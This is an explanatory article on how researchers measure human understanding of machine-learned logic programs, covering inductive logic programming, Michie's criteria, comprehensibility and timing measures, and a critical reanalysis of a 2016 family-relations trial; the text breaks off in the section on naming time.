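# Measuring how well people understand machine-learned programs

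## What does it mean to understand a machine-learned program?

In machine learning, a computer forms general rules from examples. Many learning systems store what they have learned as a mass of numbers. Others output a machine-learned program, which is something a person can read, such as logical rules, a decision tree or source code. People want such programs because they hope to check them, correct them or learn from them, and to do so they must understand them. Researchers can't observe understanding directly. They can only record what readers do, such as the answers they give, the time they take and the names they suggest.

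Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate the difference between learned weights and learned rules with data on four people's jobs, enjoyment of lego and happiness. A neural network trained on these data would be a table of numerical weights that set how much each feature counts towards the prediction. A system that learns logical rules could instead return the rule that anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys lego is happy. Either could predict whether a fifth person is happy, but someone reading the rule can also see that it predicts happiness only for people who build lego for a living, and can dispute that. A large network has too many weights for anyone to do the same by reading them.

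King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that deep neural networks often predict well without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. King gives AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as the leading example.

A decision tree also counts as a program, although it looks more like a flow chart. Each branching point tests one feature of the case, and each path ends in a decision. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) point out in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that such a tree is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language, so a system that learns trees writes programs.

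### Reading a logic program

A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives which relations hold between objects. Much of the research on human understanding uses family trees, because the relations are familiar and the programs short. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a paper of 2018, give this example:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).    % rule 1
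p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).        % rule 2
p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).        % rule 3
father(john,mary).             % fact 1
mother(mary,harry).            % fact 2
```

The labels after the % signs number the rules and facts for reference, and the computer ignores them. The words before the brackets are predicates, which name properties or relations. The last two lines are the facts that John is the father of Mary and that Mary is the mother of Harry. Lower-case names such as john stand for particular people. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. A variable keeps its value only within its own line, so the X in the first line is unrelated to the X in the second.

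The first three lines are rules. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma between two conditions means "and". So the first line means that X stands in relation p to Y if X stands in relation p1 to some Z and Z stands in relation p1 to Y. The next two lines mean that X stands in relation p1 to Y if X is the father or mother of Y.

Suppose someone now asks whether p(john,harry) is true. The answer takes four steps.

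1. Put john for X and harry for Y in the first rule. The query succeeds if some Z satisfies both p1(john,Z) and p1(Z,harry).
2. Look for a Z that satisfies p1(john,Z). The second rule allows this if John is the father of Z, and the facts supply Mary. Z is now mary.
3. Check p1(mary,harry). The second rule would need Mary to be Harry's father, and there is no such fact. The third rule needs her to be his mother, and that fact is on the list.
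4. Both conditions hold, so p(john,harry) is true.

The query p(mary,john) fails because Mary stands in relation p1 only to Harry, and no fact makes Harry the parent of anyone. Logic programs usually use the closed world assumption, under which anything that does not follow from the program counts as false.

Most readers will have noticed by now that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". Neither word appears in the program, and a reader could have carried out all four steps without thinking of them.

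### How a learning system produces one

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that produces logic programs from examples and background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić credit Stephen Muggleton with founding the field in 1991. An ILP system receives background knowledge (which here would be the facts about fathers and mothers), positive examples such as p(john,harry), and negative examples such as p(mary,john). It then searches for a program that, together with the background knowledge, implies as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. Without restrictions, there are infinitely many possible programs, so the designer sets limits, for instance on how many variables a rule may contain.

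Several programs usually fit the same examples. The pair John and Harry, for instance, also fits the narrower rule that p holds when X is the father of Y's mother. The system can reject that rule only after it gets further examples, such as a grandmother and her grandchild.

The helper predicate p1 is an instance of predicate invention, in which the learning system introduces a predicate that was not in its background knowledge. Without p1, the system could have written grandparent as four rules: X is the father of Y's father, the father of Y's mother, the mother of Y's father or the mother of Y's mother. This version gives the same answer to every question about who is whose grandparent. The program with p1 has three rules. Great-grandparent takes eight rules without p1 and still only three with it, because each extra generation doubles the number of rules in the first version and only lengthens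 one rule in the second. However, the reader of the shorter program must work out what p1 means, because a label like p1 or q2 is a private name, one that carries no meaning for the reader, whereas "mother" is a public name.

Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a session in which CIGOL, an early inductive logic programming (ILP) system by Muggleton, relied on its user to name a predicate it had invented. The session used chess positions with only two kings and a white rook on the board. The user supplied two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL invented a predicate that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labelled it p39, and printed the question "What shall I call p39?", to which the user typed "adjacent".

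Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that names of this kind make the finished program easier to understand, and they noted that the same relation might have been called "successor" in another domain. A chess player does learn far more from "adjacent" than from p39. But at that point the program's definition covered only two pairs of numbers, so a reader who trusted the name would have wrongly expected it to cover 6 and 7 as well.

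### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie's *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) listed what learning should achieve: information that is more accurate, larger in amount, or cheaper or faster to deliver. It added intelligibility to the user as a further aim. In 1988 Michie, then chief scientist at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, turned the idea of intelligibility into three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton and colleagues restate as follows.

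A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than they would after studying the training data alone. In the family example, weak learning means more correct answers about who is related by p, strong learning means printing the rules, and ultra-strong learning means that people who see the rules classify new pairs better than people who see only a list of examples. Grandparent would be a poor test of the ultra-strong criterion, since almost anyone could guess the concept from the examples. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the concept as chemistry when they tested the criterion, some thirty years after Michie proposed it.

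The step from strong to ultra-strong matters because a program can be symbolic and still be too hard for people to understand. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, written in the mid-1990s, describes work by Alen Shapiro on a chess endgame, king and pawn against king and rook, with 209,718 legal positions. A learning system produced a classifier for the endgame, a single decision tree with 83 nodes. Every node was readable, but Michie called the whole tree "an end-game theory for Martians", useless to people. Shapiro then had a chess master name eight intermediate concepts, and the system learned a small tree for each. The final theory had four levels of short rules. Michie reports that endgame specialists who put questions to this version were deeply impressed. Their impressions are some evidence, but he gives no scores comparing what they could do before and after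 reading the rules.

The same weakness shows in another of Michie's comparisons, on recognising illegal positions with two kings and a rook. Decision trees learned with some extra features classified about 98% of new cases correctly, while the best of five theories from CIGOL reached 91%. But Michie found the trees, at 40 to 50 nodes each, "bulky and opaque", and CIGOL's theories short and clear, if incomplete. He gave figures for accuracy but none for comprehensibility, so someone who disagreed about which output was clearer would have had no measurement to check.

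Machine learning probably came to focus on accuracy largely because accuracy is easier to measure than comprehensibility. Muggleton (2024), in *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility*, contrasts Michie's view of machine learning, which included both predictive accuracy and comprehensibility, with Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, which kept only predictive accuracy. Muggleton says statistical machine learning followed Mitchell because it was unclear how to measure comprehensibility. Riddle (1998) gives a similar performance-based definition, in which a program learns from experience E if its performance at tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. P could be the score of people who had read the program's output, but accuracy was the obvious choice because a computer can calculate it from held-out cases in seconds.

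Muggleton founded a field that the narrower definition put at a disadvantage, so he is hardly neutral, and ease of measurement may not have been the only cause. Michie also complained of a preoccupation with performance, but he mentioned a practical obstacle to the layered method that Shapiro used. The method needs a domain specialist for long periods, and companies could secure that time by contract while universities could not. Human trials of comprehension face a similar difficulty, since each data point requires somebody's attention.

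### Proxies and construct validity

To restore comprehensibility as a second axis, we have to measure it, so we first have to decide what "understanding" covers. Suppose one reader of the five-line program above traces every query step by step but never notices that p is the grandparent relation, while another recognizes "grandparent" at once and answers from what she knows about families. Both get p(john,harry) right. If we then delete the third line, p1 means only "father" and p(john,harry) no longer holds. The first reader will find this, but the second may well miss it. The first reader therefore understands the program better for the purpose of auditing it, though the second probably understands it better for the purpose of using its idea elsewhere.

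Any measure will capture only part of this. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for the one they care about. Muggleton and colleagues call inspection time, the time people spend studying a program before they apply it, a proxy. They reasoned that people take longer over a program they find hard, and that time is easier to measure than comprehension. But a proxy can be precise and easy to measure and still be a bad one. Inspection time, for example, doesn't distinguish a puzzled reader from a thorough one.

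Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. It is hard to establish here because understanding can't be measured directly. Researchers instead compare measures with one another, but measures can agree without capturing understanding. Michie cites experiments by Jean Hayes Michie in which the size of a rule broadly correlated with how complex people judged it to be and with how long they took to apply it. All three might track understanding, or they might track tedium, since a long rule takes longer to apply even for someone who understands it perfectly.

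A more informative check compares an easily obtained measure with what people can do afterwards. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge written explanations of learned programs. The judges preferred explanations generated by language models to templates that experts had written by hand for earlier studies, though two of the three judging models had also written explanations themselves. In a human trial, people who received the generated explanations did no better than people who had studied the examples without help. The paper describes these results as exploratory, and one trial is not enough to rule out every use of such ratings, but in this case a high rating did not go with better learning.

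There are five kinds of measure in use. Test scores record how many new cases people answer correctly after studying a program. Time measures record how long people study the program, or how long they take to name what it computes. Naming measures record whether people can give the correct everyday name, such as "grandparent", to a predicate whose name in the program doesn't reveal its meaning. Text properties, such as the number of symbols in a program, can be measured without human participants. Ratings are judgements of clarity or quality by readers or language models.

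## How can a person's understanding of a program be scored?

Schools score reading comprehension by giving children a passage, asking questions about it and counting the correct answers. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2016), Schmid, Zeller and colleagues adapted this kind of test to logic programs. They wanted an operational definition of comprehensibility, which specifies how to measure it as a number, and they knew of no earlier one.

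Muggleton and colleagues illustrate the parallel with two examples. The first is a two-sentence passage for children, in which people used to think chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after humans, but dolphins may be cleverer still. A child is asked which animals people now think may be the cleverest, and has to combine the two sentences to answer "dolphins". The second is the five-line family program from the previous section, with the question p(john,harry), whose answer the reader also has to infer.

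In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) explain why such a score was attractive. Much research on explainable AI relied on subjective views of what makes a good explanation, and reviews of the field had found that many studies never tested their explanations on the intended users.

### The four measures

The definitions use S for a population of people, P for a program and a small p for one predicate in it.

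- Comprehensibility, C(S,P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new material. They do this after brief study of P and without further sight of it, and the new material is a random sample from the domain that P covers.
- Inspection time, T(S,P), is the mean time that people from S spend studying P before they apply it to new material.
- Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is the share of people from S who give the correct public name to p when the program shows it under a private name.
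- Naming time, N(S,p), is the mean time that people from S spend studying the program before they give p a public name.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, count this work among the few attempts to define interpretability operationally. They restate C as a comparison, calling one model more comprehensible than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new random cases. They also note that this fits the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's view that understanding a text means being able to draw valid conclusions from it.

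### Brief study, no second look, and a particular population

"Brief study" is a vague phrase, and Schmid and colleagues introduced inspection time, T, to clarify it. But T only measures how long people took and doesn't limit them. Two programs can therefore have the same C even if readers needed thirty seconds for one and five minutes for the other. Most people would call the first program easier, so it makes sense to report C and T together.

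The words "without further sight" make the test closed-book, so C partly measures memory. The version of great-grandparent with no helper predicate has eight similar rules. Someone who has not worked out what it means must remember all eight, while someone who has recognised it needs to remember only one word. A strict closed-book test therefore rewards people for finding the name, apart from any help the name gives them in reasoning.

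The main trial did not follow this clause strictly. Each problem began with a page showing the program, the family facts and a drawing of the family tree, and the next page showed all three again beside the first question or the request for a name. This was probably unavoidable to some extent, because nobody can say whether Bill is Bob's grandparent without knowing who Bill's children are, and there were 21 parent facts to remember. But scores from such a test depend less on memory than the definition implies. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) omits the clause from its definition, but the 2025 paper by Ai and colleagues includes it again.

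C also depends on who takes the test, because it is a function of both S and P. A program therefore has no single comprehensibility score. Logic students could score close to 100% on the same three rules that leave people who have never seen a variable scoring close to chance. King makes the related point that different scientists may need different explanations of the same discovery.

Which names are public also depends on the population. Schmid and colleagues call a predicate public for a population S only if it belongs to the background knowledge of every person in S. "Mother" is public for a class of English speakers, but under a strict reading, one student who doesn't know the word makes it private for the whole class. In practice, researchers have to assume that everyone they recruit knows common words.

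### The seven-question test

Schmid and colleagues wrote seven questions for each of four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The program always called the relation p. Five of the questions ask whether p holds between two named people, with the options "true", "false" and "don't know". The other two are about variable bindings. They replace one of the names with a variable and ask who it could stand for. Each has five options, which for p(X,bob) are "false" (nobody fits), Bill, Alice, both Bill and Alice, and "don't know".

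The table lists the questions for grandparent. The correct answers follow from the family facts that Muggleton and colleagues print. The four people and their answers are invented.

| Question | Correct | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(bill,bob) | true | true | true | true | true |
| p(jake,harry) | true | true | true | true | true |
| p(bob,bill) | false | false | false | true | false |
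| p(mary,jo) | true | true | false | true | don't know |
| p(john,sam) | true | true | true | true | don't know |
| p(X,bob) | Bill and Alice | Bill and Alice | Bill | Bill and Alice | don't know |
| p(john,X) | Sam and Jo | Sam and Jo | Sam and Jo | Sam and Jo | don't know |
| Score | | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Study time (seconds) | | 90 | 50 | 20 | 120 |

Together the four people gave 21 correct answers out of 28, so C = 21/28 = 0.75. They studied the program for 280 seconds in all, so T = 280/4 = 70 seconds.

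Suppose the four also had to name p. Ana and Dan write "grandparent", Ben writes "grandfather" and Cleo leaves the box empty. Two of the four answer correctly, so R = 2/4 = 0.5. If Ana took 15 seconds, Ben 10 and Dan 35, then N = 60/3 = 20 seconds among those who gave a name. The definition doesn't specify how to treat Cleo's empty answer. In the trial, naming time ran until a student moved on to the next page, so students who left the box empty also had a time. If the program contained the helper predicate p1, students had to name that too, and a single time covered both names.

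Inspection time, T, should stop when a person finishes studying, but Schmid and colleagues timed each problem from its first appearance until the student had answered all seven questions. Their measure therefore doesn't separate slow reading from slow answering. If our four people needed a further 60, 80, 15 and 45 seconds to answer, their measured time would average 120 seconds instead of 70.

The individual answers are more informative than the average. Both of Ben's mistakes involve a grandmother, because he took p to mean "grandfather". He had nearly the right idea and applied it consistently. Schmid and colleagues hoped that detailed results would help to identify what makes a program hard. A pattern like Ben's could help with this, but his score of 5 could not. Cleo scored higher than Ben without needing to understand the program, by ticking "true" five times and choosing the option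 with two names twice.

Scoring also requires deciding whether to compare a reader's answers with the program's output or with the truth. The two agree for the grandparent program, which makes no mistakes, but differ for the best of CIGOL's chess theories, which classified 91% of positions correctly. A reader who applied that theory flawlessly would score 100% against the theory's own output and about 91% against the rules of chess. The first figure is the better measure of comprehension, since the reader should not lose marks for the program's mistakes. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. People can apply it easily, although it fits nothing else they know about the weather.

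### What guessing can earn

Somebody who understands nothing and always picks a substantive answer at random will still collect marks. The chance of being right is one half on each true/false question and one quarter on each binding question, because each of those has four options besides "don't know". The expected score is

5 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 3 out of 7,

or about 43%. This is the guessing baseline. Individual guessers will vary around it, and about one in eight would get five or more right.

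The "don't know" option lowers the figure. Someone who ticks boxes at random, including "don't know", can expect 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/5, or about 2.1 marks, and someone who always ticks "don't know" gets none. Students therefore do better by guessing than by admitting that they don't know. Dan worked out three answers and ticked "don't know" for the other four. If he had guessed those four, he could have expected another 1.5 marks without understanding any more. The main trial also excluded students who chose "don't know" for more than half of the questions. This rule tends to raise C because it removes people with low scores, though some of them may not have been trying.

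A tester could try to correct for guessing. If a person knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the others, the expected score is 7k + 3(1 − k), which gives k = (score − 3)/4. On this assumption, a score of 5 out of 7 (71%) corresponds to 50% understanding. The correction works only if everyone guesses when they are stuck. It gives Dan zero, although he worked out three answers.

Cleo's score of 6 out of 7 instead results from the choice of questions. Four of the five true/false answers for grandparent are "true", and the two-name option is correct for both binding questions. The seven questions were a fixed set, not the random sample of new cases that the definition requires.

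Random sampling would have caused a different problem, however. The family has 17 members, who form 272 ordered pairs of different people, and only 16 of those pairs are a grandparent and a grandchild. About three in four random samples of five pairs would contain no grandparent pair. Someone who answered "false" to everything would be right 94% of the time on average, and C would be high for any program that defined a rare relation.

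A better design would randomly draw equal numbers of true pairs and false pairs, and would vary which binding option is correct. Anyone who always gave the same true/false answer would then get half of those questions right. The drawback is that C would then depend on the mix of cases as well as on S and P, so scores from two studies would be comparable only if the studies used similar mixes. The 2020 definition by Ai and colleagues requires only that new material be "selected from the domain", which is closer to what the experimenters did. The 2025 version again requires random samples.

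### When everyone gets full marks

In March 2016 Schmid and colleagues tried out their material on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London. All had a strong background in programming, logic and Prolog, the language the rules were written in. Working on paper, they answered the seven questions for each of the four relations and then named the program. The whole task took them about 20 minutes. Thirteen of the 16 answered every question correctly, and most gave the right names whether the program used "father" and "mother" or the private names q1 and q2.

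The researchers concluded that their instructions were clear, which is what a pilot is meant to check. But the scores are a poor measure of comprehensibility because of a ceiling effect, in which too many scores are at the maximum to distinguish between good readers or between clear programs. Thirteen of the 16 students got the maximum score, so a clearer program could not have raised their scores. The mean was at least 81%, even if the other three students got nothing right, and it was probably much higher.

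Schmid and colleagues write that this group did not profit from public names or from invented predicates. The scores can't establish that, because they left no room for improvement. About a third of the students made notes on their papers, and some of the notes indicate that they named the predicates before answering the questions, without being asked. So names seem to have mattered to how some of these students worked. For the main trial in April, the researchers tested students at Osnabrück who knew less Prolog, and whose scores did vary.

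On seven questions about one relation, a group of guessers would average 3 and a group of experts 7, which leaves only four marks to distinguish levels of comprehension between them. Four such relations give 28 answers per person, but this helps only if the relations differ in difficulty.

Ai and colleagues later met the same problem with noughts and crosses. They wanted to teach people a strategy that a computer had learned for the game, but expected that many adults would already play it perfectly. In trials, they found that explanations of the strategy had no consistent effect, and they put this down partly to the game's familiarity. They therefore designed the Island Game, in which players occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has exactly the same structure as noughts and crosses, but players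 are less likely to notice this and so have more to learn.

Even then, the researchers analysed only the 58 of their 90 online recruits whose scores before training lay within one standard deviation of the mean. This excluded people with no room to improve and people who had struggled to use the interface. It also changed S, so the results describe players who began near the average and may not hold for the strongest or the weakest.

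Partial credit also spreads scores out. In the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues asked people to choose a test to help locate a fault, for example in an electrical circuit, and scored each choice by how much uncertainty it would remove. If the fault could be in any of eight places, a test that splits them four and four removes one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no test can. A split of two and six removes about 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven about 0.54. When an even split is available, these figures are also the marks, so someone who picks the second-best test gets most of the credit. To allow for scores like these, the 2025 definition replaces "mean accuracy" with "mean performance". Guessing still earns a baseline score, which now depends on how good the other options in each question are.

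### Why time, naming and size became candidate proxies

Time has no maximum, so two people who both score 7 out of 7 can still differ in how long they take. The researchers themselves wanted to use time because it is easier to measure. It requires only a clock, while a comprehension score requires questions, an answer key and a policy on guessing. Schmid and colleagues set out four hypotheses, in which ∝ means "is proportional to" and Sz(P) is the size of the program's text.

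- H1: C ∝ 1/T. A long inspection time should go with a low score.
- H2: C ∝ R. People may understand a private name such as p1 by matching it to a concept they already have, such as "parent". If so, those who find the right name should score higher.
- H3: C ∝ 1/Sz. A program that an invented predicate has shortened should be easier to understand.
- H4: R ∝ 1/N. People who take a long time to name a predicate are probably struggling, and are likely to get the name wrong.

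H4 would make naming time a proxy for recognition, as H1 makes inspection time a proxy for comprehension. This could be useful outside the laboratory, because a learning system can time someone reading its output but can't easily stop to test them. Schmid and colleagues suggest that if a user does not quickly find a name for a predicate, the system could offer examples of how the predicate behaves. For ancestor, it could highlight pairs of people in the family tree for whom the relation holds.

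The formulas are stronger than the researchers needed. If C were proportional to 1/T, a program that took twice as long to inspect would be understood half as well. If a program inspected for 30 seconds had a score of 90%, one that took two minutes would have a score of about 23%, well below the score from guessing. For the experiment, Schmid and colleagues therefore restated the hypotheses as claims about direction. H1 became that participants who comprehend a program give more correct answers in less time than participants who don't.

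This restatement also changes H1 from a comparison of programs to a comparison of people. C and T are averages that describe a program for a given population, so the original hypothesis is that people should understand programs less well if they take longer to inspect. The restated version could be true because able students are both quick and accurate on every program, even if students understand the programs that take longest to read at least as well as the others. Using reading time to choose the clearer of two programs would require the original version, and four family relations provide very few programs on which to test it.

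## Did time, naming and size predict scores in the first trial?

Schmid and colleagues ran their main trial in April 2016 with 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All had a background in logic and had passed at least a one-semester Prolog course, but they had less practice than the Imperial College students in the pilot. Three did not finish, and the researchers removed six others who had answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, leaving 78 to analyse.

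The students worked online during a class, at their own pace, and could not go back to an earlier page. After a practice problem about siblings, everyone received the same four programs in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Ancestor differs from the other three because it is recursive, which means that its definition refers to itself. Without the helper predicate it has four rules. Two of them make X an ancestor of Y if X is Y's father or mother. The other two cover more distant ancestors, and the one for fathers reads:

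```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), p(Z,Y).
```

X is also an ancestor of Y if X is the father of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. The text is short, but to check that Jake is an ancestor of his great-grandson Sam, a reader has to apply the rules three times and keep track of the people in between.

### Eight versions of each program

The researchers gave some students programs with the public names "father" and "mother", and gave others programs with q1 and q2. Each program came either with or without the invented helper predicate p1, which stands for "parent". Some students had to name the program before they answered the seven questions, and the others had to name it afterwards.

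This 2 × 2 × 2 design gives eight versions of each program. Each student had the same kind of names and the same task order throughout, but saw p1 in only two programs, either the first and third or the second and fourth. With 78 students, each version of a program had only about ten readers, so the trial was likely to miss all but large differences between versions.

Average scores were higher with public names on all four programs. For grandfather, the estimated gain was 1.55 marks out of 7 (p = 0.03). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if names had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For great-grandparent, the gain was 1.12 marks (p = 0.069), which Schmid and colleagues call marginally significant. They report no significant gain for the other two programs.

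Muggleton and colleagues explain that the private versions also replaced people's names with two-letter strings, so that father(jake,alice) became something like q1(ab,ac) and nothing on the page suggested a family. Scores may therefore have been lower partly because participants lost the familiar first names, or the whole family setting, and the trial can't separate these effects from that of the predicate names.

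Schmid and colleagues concluded that their results confirmed H1 (time) and H2 (naming) and partially confirmed H3 (size) and H4 (naming time). Muggleton and colleagues repeated these conclusions in 2018 but added that further studies were needed to strengthen the results. Muggleton repeated them in his October 2024 lecture, where he described H1 and H2 as "statistically confirmed". The evidence is much better for H2 than for the other three.

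### Faster students and higher scores

Across all the problems, the correlation between score and the logarithm of time was −0.38 (p ≤ 0.001). Using the logarithm keeps a few very slow students from dominating the result. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell in a straight line as the logarithm rose, and 0 would mean no such trend. At −0.38, time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores (0.38 squared). If both quantities followed a bell curve, the faster of two randomly chosen students would have the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

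The correlation is negative, as H1 predicts, though the introduction to the 2016 paper calls it "somewhat surprisingly" negative. It is unlikely to be pure chance. The papers don't make clear whether it was calculated from one average per student or from all 312 results (78 students times four programs). If it was calculated from all 312, the p-value would be too small, because four results from the same student are not independent. If it was calculated from the averages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.56, so the true correlation could be weak or fairly strong.

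H1 was originally about inspection time, but the recorded time also included answering the questions. A student who studied the rules for two minutes and then answered quickly could record the same time as one who skimmed the rules and worked out each answer from the text on the screen. For students who had to name the program first, the recorded time also included the naming task, unless the researchers subtracted it, which the papers don't mention.

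Researchers who study how programmers read code can avoid this problem by separating reading from answering. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes a platform by Hofmeister and colleagues on which readers first indicate that they have understood the code. The platform then stops the clock, freezes the display and opens a window for the answer. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), people read each piece of code before they answered four questions in random order. With either procedure, the Osnabrück trial could have tested H1 as its researchers had defined it.

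Removing six students could also have affected the correlation. The papers don't give their times, so what follows is inference. All six must have had low scores, because "don't know" earns no marks. If they clicked through quickly, removing them would have made the correlation look stronger, because fast, inaccurate students contradict H1. If they struggled for a long time before giving up, they fitted H1, and removing them would have made it look weaker.

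A rough calculation shows how much the six students could affect the correlation. It assumes that each student counts once and that the six scored two standard deviations below the average of the other 78. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations faster than average, including them would weaken the correlation from −0.38 to about −0.14, which would no longer be significant. If they were 1.5 standard deviations slower, it would strengthen to about −0.49. The fast case seems more likely, since ticking "don't know" takes little time. Reporting the correlation with and without these six students would have shown their actual effect.

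The fixed order of the programs causes another difficulty. Students took about five minutes on the first program, including the naming, and got faster with later ones. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the students needed less time to look at the family tree and the facts. Such speeding up is common, and *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* suggests discarding the first result or two, or using them only to assess the participants, but the Osnabrück analysis included all four programs.

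Ancestor came last, so students presumably spent the least time on it. Yet its mean score was only about 4.2 out of 7, while the other three programs had means between 5.7 and 6.2. Students therefore seem to have understood least the program they finished fastest, whereas H1, in its original form as a comparison between programs, predicts the opposite. This isn't a fair refutation, because practice had shortened the later times, and Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or boredom may have lowered the ancestor scores. But "confirmed" applies at most to the claim about people, not to the one about programs.

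### Students who found the right name

Two raters judged whether each student had given p a correct name. The table shows the mean scores out of 7, with the number of students in brackets.

| Program | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | Share who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 36% |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 64% |
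| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 69% |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 41% |

On every program, students who found the right name scored higher than those who gave a wrong one. The gap ranges from 1 mark for great-grandparent to 2.67 for ancestor, and p is below 0.001 for all four programs. This is the most consistent result of the trial. The comparison is between students on the same program, so the fixed order is much less of a problem here than it is for time.

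The wrong names help explain the size of the gaps. For grandparent, they were often too narrow, such as "grandfather", the mistake that lost Ben only two marks in the invented example. For ancestor, they were typically too broad, such as "related". Everyone in a family tree is related in some sense, so a student who took p to mean this would have had little reason to tick "false" for any pair. The mean of 3.08 for wrong names is about what a student would score by guessing.

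A correct name is a good sign that a student understood a program better than a classmate who got the name wrong, but it doesn't indicate how well either of them understood it. The 18 students who gave great-grandparent a wrong name averaged 5.78, slightly more than the 32 who named ancestor correctly, and the 46 who misnamed grandfather still got 74% of the answers right. Schmid and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise H2 as the claim that comprehensibility "means to be able to give a meaningful name to a program".

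The figures for grandfather may have a further problem. Both the 2016 paper and the 2018 article print the main rule of the version with p1 as follows:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

Since p1 means "parent", this rule defines a parent of Y's father rather than Y's grandfather. In the trial's family, it makes p(matilda,harry) true, although Matilda is Harry's grandmother. It makes p(jake,ted) false, although Jake is Ted's grandfather, because Jake is the father of Ted's mother. The correct rule is father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).

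The mistake may be only in the papers. If the students saw it too, "grandfather" was the wrong name for roughly half of the students, and careful readers could have scored lower than careless ones. This might help to explain why fewer students named grandfather correctly than any other program, even ancestor. It might also explain why the effect of public names on the grandfather scores depended on whether p1 was present (p = 0.017), which is otherwise puzzling. The low naming figure has more ordinary possible explanations, though, since grandfather came first and "grandparent" is an easy slip.

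Deciding whether a name was correct was not always straightforward either. One student given private names described grandparent as "X and Y are connected via an internode". This is accurate, and arguably the best possible description of a program about q1, q2 and people called ab and ac. But the definition of predicate recognition requires an everyday name, so a strict rater would mark the answer wrong even though the student had understood the structure.

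The table also doesn't show that finding the name caused the higher scores. Muggleton and colleagues point out that being better able to solve the questions may instead help someone to recognise the relation. Good students may also do well at both tasks. And the table pools students with public and private names, so if public names made it easier both to answer the questions and to name the program, they would have produced part of the gap.

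The trial also tested whether naming a program improves scores, by having some students look for a name before they saw the questions. The researchers expected this to help, because someone who knows that p means "grandparent" can answer from general knowledge without running through the rules, but in general it didn't. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowing the name is the main reason for higher scores. Students told to look for a name may not have found the right one, and students in the other group may have looked for one anyway, as some did in the pilot.

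### The effect of the invented predicate

H3 was that people understand a program better when its text is shorter. Textual complexity measures length by counting occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables. p1 cuts great-grandparent from 96 to 24, by far the largest reduction of the four, but makes grandfather slightly longer, from 18 to 21. Schmid and colleagues therefore predicted that p1 would help most with great-grandparent.

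An estimated benefit appeared only among students who had private names and who named the program after answering the questions. In that group, p1 was associated with an estimated gain of 1.59 marks (p = 0.09), which misses the usual threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about a quarter of a mark to a gain of about 3.4 marks, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a very large one.

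"Partially confirmed" is a generous description, because the researchers had specified the program in advance but not the group of students. Great-grandparent has four combinations of names and task order in which p1 could have helped. Even if p1 had no effect in any of them, there would be about a 31% chance of at least one two-sided p-value of 0.09 or lower.

There is a case for the generous reading, however, because a real benefit might well appear only where people found the program difficult. Schmid and colleagues note that this condition was the hardest, since these students had neither familiar names nor a prompt to think about the meaning. The mean score on great-grandparent was 6.2 out of 7, so the other students had little room to improve.

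The order of the programs may also have hidden part of any benefit from including p1. The students who read great-grandparent without p1 were the ones who had just seen p1 in the grandparent program, so they might have applied the idea of "parent" as a building block to the eight long rules. Anyone who had recognised grandfather and grandparent could also guess what came next, whichever version they saw. Giving each student only one program would avoid this, but the trial would need several times as many students.

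Ancestor was the only program on which the highest score came in the private-name condition without the invented predicate, a result the researchers called astonishing. The invented predicate, p1, hardly shortens the text (from 30 to 27) and adds another unfamiliar symbol for the reader to interpret. The result would fit the idea that an invented predicate helps only if it saves a lot of text, but with about ten students per version it could easily be noise.

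### Slow names and wrong names

For H4, the researchers compared how long students took to name a program. Students who gave the correct name were faster on average than those who gave a wrong one for grandfather, grandparent and great-grandparent, but not for ancestor.

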